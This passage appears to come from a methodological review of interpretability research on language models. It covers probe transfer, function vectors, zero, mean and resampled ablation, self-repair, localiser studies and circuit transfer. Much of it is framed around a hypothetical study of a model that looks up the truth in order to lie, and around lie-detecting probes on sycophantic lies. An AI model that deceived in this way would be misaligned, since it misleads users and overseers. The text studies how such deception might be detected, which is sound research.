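This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly expected, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the probe trained in B is nearly perfect there, a probe whose scores agree with it must also do well. Plotting the two probes' scores against each other on the same B inputs is therefore more informative than comparing their weights.

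How well a probe transfers also depends on whether the model is a base or an assistant version. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistant versions. A frozen probe's failure in an assistant model may therefore reflect the final training as much as it reflects anything about lying.

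### *Steerable but Not Decodable*

Probes can also miss information that would be enough to change the model's behaviour. Nadaf tested this with function vectors, which make a model perform a task without worked examples. Nadaf built each one like a concept vector, from 15 prompts with examples and 15 without, and added it to the residual stream on new prompts to steer the model. The study covered 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms or capitals, in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with eight templates per task.

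The vectors carried over well to templates other than the one they came from. These are the results for some of the tasks in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Steering accuracy, same template | Steering accuracy, other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | 85% | 89% |
| Past tense | 89% | 79% |
| English to Spanish | 83% | 66% |
| Antonym | 74% | 74% |
| Capital of a country | 67% | 63% |
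| Synonym | 36% | 32% |

Nadaf reports the best accuracy over all layers and steering strengths, which raises both columns. A vector that worked well on its own template usually worked well on others, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. Once the task was known, the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most another 1.1% of the variance. These results are for steering vectors, which change behaviour, so they don't show that a probe would transfer between the same templates.

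Nadaf tested whether the answers were readable using the logit lens, which applies the model's final step for predicting the next token to the activations at an earlier layer. It needs no training. Nadaf counted an answer as readable if it was among the top ten tokens for more than 10% of prompts at some layer. In ten of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the answer was not readable at any layer. The opposite happened in only three. For capitals in the base Llama model, steering peaked at 88%, while the logit lens never exceeded 5.6%.

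Some of that gap probably comes from the scoring. Steering counted as successful if the capital appeared anywhere in five generated tokens, whereas the logit lens had to predict the capital's first token as the next token. Even after steering, the lens found the right token for at most 7.8% of capitals at any layer. At the last layer, the lens should nearly match the model's actual prediction, so probably either many of the capitals came later in the answer or the two measures defined the correct token differently. The largest gap, 96% against 4.7%, is for naming a word's first letter, and a single letter can easily appear by chance in three tokens of text.

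Nadaf also tried stronger ways of reading the activations. A version of the lens that rescales each unit closed only one of 14 gaps (this check counted 14 cases instead of ten). A probe with a hidden layer, which can detect non-linear patterns, recovered the answer in five of the original ten cases. Three of the other five involve the colours of objects, where probes trained on shuffled labels already score 88% or more, which leaves too little room above the control to tell whether the information is missing. Only the last two cases, first letters in one model and synonyms in another, remain as evidence for steering through information that no decoder could find.

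The five recovered cases are more useful for a two-condition study. For capitals in the base Llama model, the non-linear probe had the right token in its top ten 40% of the time, 27 percentage points more than its control. Even if a frozen linear probe and a linear probe trained in B both fail in B, the head may still carry the information, and it may still affect the answer.

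## Removing the component in the second condition

Recordings and probes can show that the lookup heads carry the true answer while the model lies, but the model might produce the same lies without them. Ablating the heads tests this only if it is done on lying prompts, because a model could need the heads to state a fact on honest prompts but not to avoid stating it when lying.

The researcher needs to predict what the ablation will change. Suppose every question offers two answers and the document shows which is true. A model that looks up the truth to avoid it will choose the false answer almost every time. If ablation stops the lookup, the model has no information about which answer to avoid, so it should choose the false one only about half the time. With open-ended questions, the same ablation could leave the rate of false answers unchanged, because nearly any invented answer is false.

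### Checking the intervention and the score

Transformer software usually joins the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one list, multiplies the list by a matrix that mixes them, and adds the result to the residual stream. Huang found a program that set a head-sized slice to zero after the mixing, which removes a little of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. In GPT-2 small, the effects from this version correlated at 0.057 with those from the correct version, which zeroes the slice before the mixing. The two versions shared none of their top five heads.

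The score also has to be able to fall when the component is removed. GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of Huang's copying sequences correctly and solved none of the arithmetic problems. Accuracy on the arithmetic couldn't fall any further, and accuracy on the copying could miss real damage, since the probability of the right word could fall from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the answer. Huang therefore measured log-probability. Accuracy also has less room to fall when one condition is harder than the other. If a model scores 95% on two-choice questions in the localising condition and 55% in the recording condition, reducing it to guessing lowers accuracy by 45 points in the first and only 5 in the second.

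### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

To see what each kind of ablation removes, treat a head's output on input x as a single number and split it in two, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does in a study of heads that emerge when developers train models to reason:

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average over some reference set of inputs, and δ(x) is how far its output on x differs from that average. If δ has variance σ², the methods compare as follows:

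| Method | Output becomes | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | μ² + σ² |
| Mean | μ | σ² |
| Resampled | μ + δ(x′), from another input x′ | 2σ² |

Zero ablation can exaggerate a head's importance. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats Neel Nanda's example of a head that adds roughly 100 to the residual stream whatever the input. Later layers were trained with that 100 present, so removing it could badly damage the model even though the head passes on no information about the input. Zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task can also give later, relevant components inputs unlike any they normally receive, according to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024).

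Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This preserves a constant output, such as 100, but it can also preserve the signal under study. Suppose a head writes the same "answer falsely" signal on every lying prompt and doesn't write it on honest prompts. Replacing its output with the average over lying prompts changes nothing, while using the average over honest prompts removes the signal. The researcher therefore has to report which condition supplied the average. The average can also be a value the head never outputs, such as zero for a head that outputs +5 on half the prompts and −5 on the rest.

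Mean ablation may also have too small an effect to distinguish one set of heads from another. This often happened in preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, which used zero ablation instead and treated a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

How the average is taken also matters. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) averages over 20,000 samples separately for each token position. When it zeroes a component, it leaves the start-of-text token unchanged, because attention heads may attend to that token when no other stands out.

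Resampled ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a different input. The replacement may carry wrong information, such as Rome for a question about France, so the drop in performance can then reflect both the wrong information added and the right information lost. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) found that resampling usually did the most damage in language and vision models. The least damaging method varied with the model and setting, so the average squared change is only a rough guide to damage.

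The choice of replacement value sometimes makes little difference. *Successor Heads* (2023) studies heads that help a model continue a series, such as Monday to Tuesday. Its analysis of how these heads reduce prediction error gave 27% for continuing a series with mean ablation and 30% with resampling. For copying, the figures were 8.4% and 6.2%. Running both methods takes little extra effort, and a result that appears with both is much less likely to come from the replacement value.

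### Self-repair

Ablating an important head can have little effect, because later components may make up for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might have encouraged backups.

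Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for individual heads. A head's direct effect is how far its own output raises the logit of the correct next token (the token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities), leaving out whatever later components do with that output. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

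Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, and resampling the head reduces that effect to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda resampled every head in Pythia-1B, one at a time, across a million tokens of ordinary text, and ran similar tests on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

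Some of this repair doesn't require any later component to react. Before predicting a token, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, which lowers this number to S′ and scales up everything that remains. For a head in the last layer, with nothing after it but this rescaling,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

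If the original logit is 10, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the direct effect falls by 0.5, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling alone offsets almost two-fifths of the loss. Rushing and Nanda tentatively attribute about 30% of self-repair to rescaling. For one head in Pythia-160M, among the tokens where its direct effect was highest, the ratio was above 1 for 91% with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation can therefore understate a head's importance as well as overstate it.

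Self-repair can also create a false difference between conditions. For example, a head might have a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit for both honest and lying prompts, but later components restore 0.1 when the model is honest and 0.4 when it lies. Ablating the head then lowers the logit by 0.4 on honest prompts and 0.1 on lying prompts, so the head seems much less important when the model lies. Reporting the direct effect alongside the total effect would reveal this, although direct effects miss heads that work by passing information to later components. The researcher can also hold later components at their original activations during the ablation, or ablate likely backups at the same time.

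### Units that did no more damage than controls

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) selected units with one set of items, then tested the ablated models on separate benchmarks. They used 11 language models and five vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters.

Like AlKhamissi and colleagues, they localised theory-of-mind units with ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories, and arithmetic units with 100 hard sums (numbers from 100 to 200) and 100 easy ones (1 to 20). For each unit, they averaged activations over the tokens of each item and calculated a Welch t-value. They then set 1% of a model's units to zero, either those with the highest t-values, those with the lowest, or a random set redrawn 15 times for each model.

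The language models answered multiple-choice questions from three theory-of-mind benchmarks, which were based on short stories, longer narratives and conversations. They also attempted 4,914 mathematics problems. The vision-language models took two benchmarks that combine images with reasoning. Removing the top units did not reduce performance significantly more than removing the controls on any of these six tests. On the mathematics problems, removing the bottom units reduced performance significantly more than removing either the top or the random ones. Removing the arithmetic units also reduced performance more than removing the theory-of-mind units on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks.

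The result for the bottom units is less surprising than Jamaa and colleagues suggest. They describe these units as the least active during the task, but they ranked the units by signed t-value. The bottom units from the arithmetic localiser therefore respond more to easy sums than to hard ones, and could well matter for mathematics.

The comparison with random units is fairer, and removing the top units did no more damage than removing random ones. One reason could be noise in the localiser. With ten stories of each kind, 1% of units would have a t above about 2.6 even if none of them responded to the contrast. A unit whose activation differed by a full standard deviation would have an expected t of about 2.2, so it would miss the cut-off more often than not. With 100 stories of each kind, its expected t would be about 7. The arithmetic localiser had 100 items of each kind, which may be part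 of why removing its units did more damage to theory of mind.

The tests were also rather weak. A paired t-test on 11 models detects a difference only if its average is at least 0.67 times its standard deviation across models, or 1.24 times with five models. Finally, the models had to generate the letter of the chosen option, so an ablation that disrupted the answer format would have lowered every score, regardless of its effect on reasoning. These weaknesses make it hard to conclude that the localisers found nothing relevant. But a claim that a localiser has found theory-of-mind units needs positive evidence, which this study did not provide.

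### The outlier objection

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) offers another explanation for the large effect that AlKhamissi and colleagues found when they zeroed language units. A few units in each layer have activations up to 20 times as large as the others, and even storing these outliers with less precision can ruin a model's performance. If a localiser picks out some of them, zeroing the selected set will damage nearly every ability, and the result will look like the loss of a language network.

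Hanna and colleagues argue that a localiser based on activation differences tends to find outliers because they are so large. This argument doesn't quite hold for a localiser that ranks units by t. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both the difference between conditions and the variation among items by 20, so t stays the same. But an outlier can still be selected if it responds consistently to the contrast, and removing a single one might be enough to cause the damage.

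Random controls do little to rule this out. If a model has ten such units, a random 1% of all units will miss all of them about 90% of the time. Removing the random units would then do little damage, even if outliers caused all the damage from removing the selected set. AlKhamissi and colleagues saw a nine-point drop from removing random units in Gemma-2B. Those random sets could have included outliers, but nobody seems to have checked.

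Several tests would answer the objection:

- List the typical activation size of every selected unit beside the average for its layer.
- Remove the outliers from the set, for example those above five times the layer's average, and repeat the ablation. If most of the damage remains, outliers didn't cause it.
- Ablate only the outliers. If this does as much damage as ablating the whole set, the other units add little.
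- Replace each unit with its mean instead of zero, which leaves the constant part of a large activation in place.

Matching the controls by size is harder, because there may be no unselected units as large as the outliers. Jamaa and colleagues' results offer some indirect evidence that their localisers did not regularly select outliers. If they had, removing the top units should have done much more damage than removing random ones, and it did not. The results provide little evidence about the language localiser, which uses a different contrast.

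### Theory of mind and pragmatics

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used a much larger localiser to test whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics. Pragmatics is the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony or indirect requests. They selected units using one collection of stories, ablated those units, and tested the models on other researchers' benchmarks.

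The localisers came from four groups of stories modelled on brain-imaging studies: false beliefs and desires, deceit and irony, economic games, and moral intent. GPT-5 wrote 100 items for each type of story, 1,400 in all. The economic-game items control wording especially closely because the target and control share a story and differ only in the question. For example, one question asks what a player believes about a low offer, and the other asks how much money he will have.

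The team built eight localisers from these stories. Some compared all the targets, pooled together, with all the controls. Stricter "conjunctive" versions scored each unit by its lowest t across every pairing of a target type with a control type, so a unit had to respond differently to the targets than to each kind of control. The team kept the significant units with the largest absolute t, up to 1% of the model. A control set contained the same number of units with the smallest absolute t.

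The researchers ablated either the selected units or the control units in 20 models by setting them to zero. They tested each model on 19 to 24 theory-of-mind and pragmatics datasets that it could answer above chance, and used BLiMP (grammar) and SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) to measure general language ability. Averaged over models and localisers, ablating the selected units lowered performance by 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.30 on pragmatics. These figures come from a regression that normally uses log-odds. On that scale, a fall of 0.25 would take a model from 70% to about 64.5%. Ablating the selected units lowered performance more than ablating the controls, but only by 0.06 on theory of mind and 0.07 on pragmatics, which would be a little over one percentage point from the same starting level.

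The averages conceal large differences between localisers. In this table, a positive number is a drop in performance:

| Localiser | Theory of mind, beyond control ablation | Pragmatics, beyond control ablation | Language benchmarks, compared with intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic games | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Beliefs and desires | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Beliefs and desires, conjunctive | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
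| Deceit and irony | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Deceit and irony, conjunctive | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| Moral intent | −0.11 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Beliefs and deceit, conjunctive | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| All stories together | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Only for the first three localisers did removing the selected units do clearly or marginally more damage than removing the control units. Removing the units selected with the deceit and irony stories damaged pragmatics no more than removing the controls did, even though those stories seem closest to pragmatics. With the conjunctive version, removing the control units did credibly more damage than removing the selected ones.

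The evidence that the effect is specific to social reasoning is weak. Removing the economic-game units, which had the largest effect, also credibly reduced general language ability. For the other localisers, the drop in language ability was not credibly above zero, but this comparison uses only two datasets. In the overall analysis, the interval for the drop in language ability ran from −0.10 to 0.35, which includes a drop as large as the one for theory of mind. Tsvilodub and colleagues had predicted more damage to pragmatics than to general language. The difference was 0.17, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.41, so the data didn't support that prediction.

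In a further test, 13 models read what each of several boxes contained, then had to complete a statement about one box. For most localisers, ablating the selected units reduced performance on this task more than on theory of mind or pragmatics. It affected analogies less consistently. Some of the units may therefore help to keep track of people and objects, which false-belief stories and many conversations also require.

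Different controls may explain why Tsvilodub and colleagues found an effect and Jamaa and colleagues did not. Many of Tsvilodub and colleagues' control units, with t-values near zero, may have been idle, so removing the selected units could easily have had a larger effect than removing the controls. Jamaa and colleagues compared their top units with random ones and with units that responded strongly in the opposite direction. Neither study matched its controls to the selected units by layer and activation size.

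### Heads that also mattered in the control condition

Ablating a component can show that it isn't specific to the behaviour the researcher used to find it. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, studied prompts in which all the worked examples have the same label. After eight examples labelled "cat", models answered "cat" even when the next description plainly fitted a dog. Accuracy was 12% or lower in all six models, compared with 51–86% when the examples used both labels equally.

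In Pythia-1B, Liu found two heads whose outputs pushed most strongly towards the wrong label. Patching one of them, by replacing its activation with the one from a balanced prompt, closed 16.7% of the gap in the probability of "dog", and patching four heads closed 87.6%. From these results alone, a researcher might conclude that these heads cause fixation.

Liu then set the two label-pushing heads to zero. The model still almost never answered "dog" on the one-label prompts, and it did worse on the balanced prompts, where there was no fixation to remove. Liu concluded that the heads promote labels in general. The evidence could be stronger, because Liu gives no figures for this ablation and zeroing can do damage of its own. Liu also describes the four patched heads as unnecessary in the discussion, but the reported ablation removed the two label-pushing heads, only one of which was among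 those four. Still, without the balanced prompts, the failed ablation could have been misread as evidence that the heads were specific to fixation and the model had compensated for their loss through self-repair.

### What a selective effect looks like

To show that a set of components matters for one function in particular, a researcher needs at least two tasks and two sets of components. In the lying study, the second task could be subject–verb agreement under the same instruction to lie, and the second set could be heads from an agreement localiser. These invented numbers are falls in the log-probability of the expected answer:

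| Outcome | Heads ablated | Lookup task | Agreement task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | lookup heads | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| | agreement heads | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Fragile task | lookup heads | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| | agreement heads | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Generally important heads | lookup heads | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| | agreement heads | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Ablating the lookup heads lowers the lookup score by 0.90 in all three outcomes. Measuring agreement after the same ablation rules out the third outcome but doesn't distinguish the first two. Only ablating the agreement heads shows whether any comparable damage would impair lookup. Neuropsychologists call the first pattern a double dissociation, in which two patients with different brain injuries have each lost an ability that the other has kept.

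It is safest to compare results within a column of such a table, because a fall of 0.90 on one task and 0.70 on another may not mean the same amount of damage, whereas two falls on the same task are comparable. In a double dissociation, each set does more damage than the other to its own task. The intact model must also be able to do both tasks. Huang's test of specificity compared copying with arithmetic, but GPT-2 small got no arithmetic right even before the ablation, so the ablation had no arithmetic ability to impair. The table should also include matched control heads, because two selected sets could differ from each other even if one of them does no more damage than its controls.

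None of the localiser studies described here produced this pattern for theory of mind. Jamaa and colleagues found the reverse in one column, where removing the arithmetic units damaged theory of mind more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. Tsvilodub and colleagues had no localiser for a different function, so they could compare tasks but not two functional sets of units.

Hanna and colleagues came closer by testing whether components are sufficient instead of whether they are necessary. They found circuits for ten tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks were about the form of language, such as agreement, and five were about using it, such as recalling capitals. To test a circuit, they ran the model while replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from an altered prompt that calls for a different answer. Its faithfulness is

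F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the intact model's score, m_∅ is the score when the whole model runs on the altered prompt, and m_C is the score when only the circuit receives the original. If these are 0.8, −0.6 and 0.59, then F = 1.19/1.4 = 0.85, which was the minimum they required for a circuit on its own task.

They then ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits did better on other tasks of their own kind, whether form or use, than on tasks of the other kind. The circuits shared few connections, and this overlap alone would have shown almost no sign of the division. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 between two tasks about form and 0.11 between a task about form and one about use.

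## Testing whether the component does the same work in both conditions

Ablation can't show whether the lookup heads do the same work when a model lies as when it is honest. To test this, a researcher can run the localiser in both conditions and compare the heads it finds, run a circuit found in one condition on prompts from the other, or move activations from one condition into the other.

### Localising in both conditions

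If the same heads look up facts whether or not the model is lying, a localiser run on lying prompts should select mostly the same heads as one run on honest prompts. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) compared rules of grammar in this way. They used BLiMP, which has 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of 67 rules, each pair containing one grammatical sentence and one that breaks the rule. For each rule, in each of seven models, they selected the 1% of residual-stream units whose absolute activation at the last token was most reliably larger for the grammatical sentences.

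They first checked how well two lists for the same rule agreed, by splitting the pairs in half and localising on each half. This gives a ceiling for comparisons between rules. The table shows the average percentage of units that two lists share:

| Lists compared | Shared units |
|---|---|
| Same rule, two halves of the data | 63–95% |
| Two rules about determiners and nouns ("this sketch", "these sketches") | 69% |
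| Two rules about subjects and verbs | 40% |
| Two rules about words such as "herself" | 23% |
| Rules from two different types of agreement | 15–23% |
| An agreement rule and some other rule | 6–8% |
| Two random lists | 1% |

Different types of agreement share more units with each other than with other rules, so Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for the models. The evidence is strongest for agreement between determiners and nouns, where two rules shared 86% of their units. The sentences in a pair differ in the noun for one rule and in the determiner for the other, so the word that changes can't explain the overlap.

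The evidence for a category that covers all three types of agreement is weaker. As a control, the team replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but broke no rule. The units that responded to these substitutions made up 13% of the agreement lists, which is almost as high as the overlap between the least similar types of agreement. Some of the overlap between types may therefore come from units that respond to any odd word.

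A second control was less informative than Kryvosheieva and colleagues suggest. They labelled grammatical sentences "grammatical" or "ungrammatical" at random, ran the localiser on two halves of the data, and got an overlap of 1.03%. They took this to rule out the effects of templates and of units with unusually large activations. But random labels remove any systematic difference between the conditions, so the localiser would select units almost at random whatever those units respond to. For instance, if grammatical sentences are also more probable, the localiser would select units that respond to probability in both halves of the real data, but this control would not detect them.

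Ablating a rule's own units lowered accuracy on new pairs for that rule by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The average drop ranged from 0.8 to 20.9 points across models. These ablations don't show that two rules depend on the units they share. To test that, a researcher would need to ablate only the shared units, then an equal number of unshared ones, and test both rules each time. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of shared units is mainly correlational.

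Low overlap is ambiguous too. In Gemma-3-4B, the agreement lists for English shared 10% of their units with those for Russian and 2% with those for Chinese. Across 57 languages, overlap was higher between languages with similar syntax. The model may be doing different work in Chinese, or the same work with different units.

For the lying study, the researcher can compare the overlap between honest and lying lists with the overlap between lists from the same condition. Suppose two honest lists of twelve heads share ten, and two lying lists share nine. If an honest list and a lying list also share nine, the instruction to lie makes little difference to which heads the localiser selects. If they share only three, mostly different heads respond when the model lies, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference.

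### Heads with several jobs

A head that appears on both lists may still be polysemantic, meaning it does different jobs on different inputs. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe an example in Claude Haiku 3.5, a model from their company, Anthropic. Earlier research had identified an early-layer head that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to a previous one. When Luger and colleagues examined its attention across a wide range of text, they found two other jobs. The model splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

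Different tokens can produce similar activations, so what looks like three jobs might be one. To check, Luger and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest. The three jobs formed separate clusters in the head's queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and in its outputs. They treat such clusters as a source of hypotheses, because a direction with a lot of variation may not affect what the head does. But the clusters and the attention patterns together made them fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

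Knowing the head's jobs was not enough to predict exactly when it does each one. All years from 1000 to 1999 split in the same way, but when the year in a fixed prompt varied, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

A researcher who found this head using line breaks and then recorded it on a history text would see it respond strongly to the dates, and might report that the model was measuring line widths.

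Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, concluding that a component's function has changed when its original label was just too narrow. An earlier study had described another head in the same model as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but the natural texts that activated it most contained no such questions. Its activations formed one continuous cloud, and in each example it seemed to pick out whatever content the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat. Different features were active for multiple choice, for judging sentiment and for dialogue, but the head's weights mapped several kinds of "relevant content" to nearly the same place. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one broad job, although they haven't found a description precise enough to test. A researcher who localised it with multiple-choice questions and recorded it on dialogue could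 wrongly conclude that its function had changed.

A head's output is a vector, so a head that does two jobs can write each result in a different direction, and later layers can tell the results apart. In the lying study, a lookup head may be doing a second job if it is equally active in both conditions but writes in a new direction when the model lies.

### Running a circuit on a different version of the task

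Comparing lists of components doesn't show whether those found in one condition are enough to produce the behaviour in the other. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with 32 variants of four tasks: naming the person who receives something in a story, recalling which object is in which box, adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence. The variants of each task differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit consisting of the top 5% of the model's connections.

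They then ran each circuit on another variant of the same task and measured its faithfulness, or how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour. They compared this with the faithfulness of the circuit found on that second variant. This is a fair standard, because some variants may be harder to reproduce with any 5% of connections. A circuit failed to transfer if it fell short by more than the sampling noise in the test prompts. The counts are pairs of variants, summed over up to three models:

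| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way only | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver in a story | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. The box task supplied 101 of the pairs and 70 of the 86 one-way results, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Some of its failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for prompts that asked about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth. But the criterion counts even small shortfalls as failures if they exceed the noise, so some of the 86 pairs may differ very little.

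One-way transfer can occur when one variant requires everything the other does, plus something more. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for two didn't work for three. Lying may be related to honest answering in the same way. If a lying model looks up the truth and then avoids it, a circuit found on honest prompts lacks the avoidance step and will fail on lying prompts, even if the lookup heads work the same way in both conditions. A researcher should therefore test both directions before concluding that the heads' function has changed.

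Overlap between circuits predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.45 share about 62% of their connections, so circuits can have most of their connections in common even when neither works on the other's variant.

A circuit found on a mixture of both conditions can work in each without performing a common function. In Llama, Rai and colleagues found that the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for boxes had 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the separate circuits scored on their own tasks (0.92 and 0.60). This circuit mostly combined two separate mechanisms, since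 15% of its connections were only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit, while 28% were in both.

Rai and colleagues separate such mixtures by grouping prompts according to which connections matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, the groups largely matched the variants. For the other pairs, the circuits weren't consistently more distinct than those from random groups, so the method seems to detect only the clearest differences.

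As with ablation, success on both variants doesn't rule out that a head does a different job in each.

### The same two heads on different prompts

Another test is to keep the heads fixed and check whether intervening on them has the same effect on new prompts. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) did this while repeating a 2024 study of how models respond when a prompt contradicts a fact. After "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", GPT-2 small usually repeats the false answer, Google. The 2024 study traced the outcome largely to a few attention heads. Multiplying two of these heads' attention to the false answer by five produced many more true answers, presumably because these heads suppress copying. Dotsinski and colleagues call this an ablation, although it strengthens the heads' attention.

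They then changed the first word of the prompt, or replaced the repeated sentence with a question such as "What company developed iPhone?" The table gives the percentage of true answers among those that were either the true or the false word.

| Prompt | True answers before | True answers after |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine", repeated sentence | 5% | 46% |
| "Review", repeated sentence | 2% | 31% |
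| "Validate", repeated sentence | 6% | 50% |
| "Redefine", question | 50% | 94% |

After the intervention, true answers rose only from 50% to 64% of all 4,329 question prompts, so the last row is less impressive than it looks. About 1,400 of the prompts got an answer that was neither the true word nor the false one.

The effect also varied by subject, and was large enough to make true answers more common than false ones only for cars, computers and telecommunications. Prompts about cars and computers made up over half of the original data, and most were about who made a product whose name starts with the maker's name, such as the Honda Aviator. These prompts therefore already contained the true answer, unlike questions such as which country a celebrity is from.

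The heads may do the same work despite these differences. Suppose the intervention always lowers the false word's logit by 2. A prompt on which the false word led the true one by 1.5 will now get the true answer, but one on which it led by 3 won't, although the heads had the same effect on both. Comparing the logit changes would show whether the heads' effect differs between prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues do report that the heads contributing most to the outcome differed slightly for the less common subjects. In Llama-3.1-8B, they couldn't find a comparable pair of heads. Switching off the main copying head, or strengthening two heads that favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

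### Moving an activation to another prompt

When patching an activation into another prompt, the researcher can predict which answer it should produce. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) applied four tests to attention heads in three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

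1. Necessity: set a head to zero at every token and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. The head's score is the fall on one task minus the largest fall on any other task. The five best heads form the set for that task.
2. Decodability: train a probe on the heads' activations to predict which kind of task the prompt contains.
3. Repair: set the heads to zero, then restore their original activations at only the prompt's tokens or only the answer's, and measure how much of the damage disappears.
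4. Transfer: take a head's activation from a source prompt that asks for one operation and insert it into a matched target prompt that asks for another. If the head carries the choice of operation, the model should switch to the source prompt's answer.

Many heads passed the first three tests. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, which included a control task of recalling facts, the selected heads clearly mattered more for their own task than for the others. Probes identified the task with 76–93% accuracy, but heads picked at random from the same layers were at least as informative, so this test was easy to pass.

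No head was selected for more than one task in any model. This is weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because the score penalises heads that also matter for other tasks. Scores of this kind are therefore a poor choice for comparing lists of selected heads across conditions.

Quirke's main example is clock times in Qwen. Setting the five selected heads to zero lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on this task and by at most 0.486 on any other. Restoring the highest-ranked head's activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired 6%. This made the head a promising candidate for passing on information about which operation the question asks for.

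Quirke then moved its activation from a prompt whose answer was a time some hours later into one whose answer was a time some hours earlier. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which makes that answer about 3.4 times as probable. None of this rise can count as evidence for a transfer of addition, because the source answer also became more probable when there was no change of operation to transfer. In this same-computation control, the source and target prompts required the same operation in different forms, and the log-probability of the source answer rose by 1.338, making it about 3.8 times as probable. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more probable. The patch was carrying over something general about the source prompt.

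This may be partly because the head is in the first layer, where heads read only the unprocessed tokens. Its activation could include the word "after" or "before", but it could equally include the hours in the question, and patching the whole activation transfers everything in it.

The table shows this head and the others that had most of their effect at the prompt's tokens. Repair can exceed 100% if the model does slightly better than it did before the ablation.

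| Model and task | Heads patched | Damage repaired at prompt tokens | Change in log-probability of source answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | first-ranked | 82% | +1.209 |
| Llama, digits | third-ranked | 100% | +0.001 |
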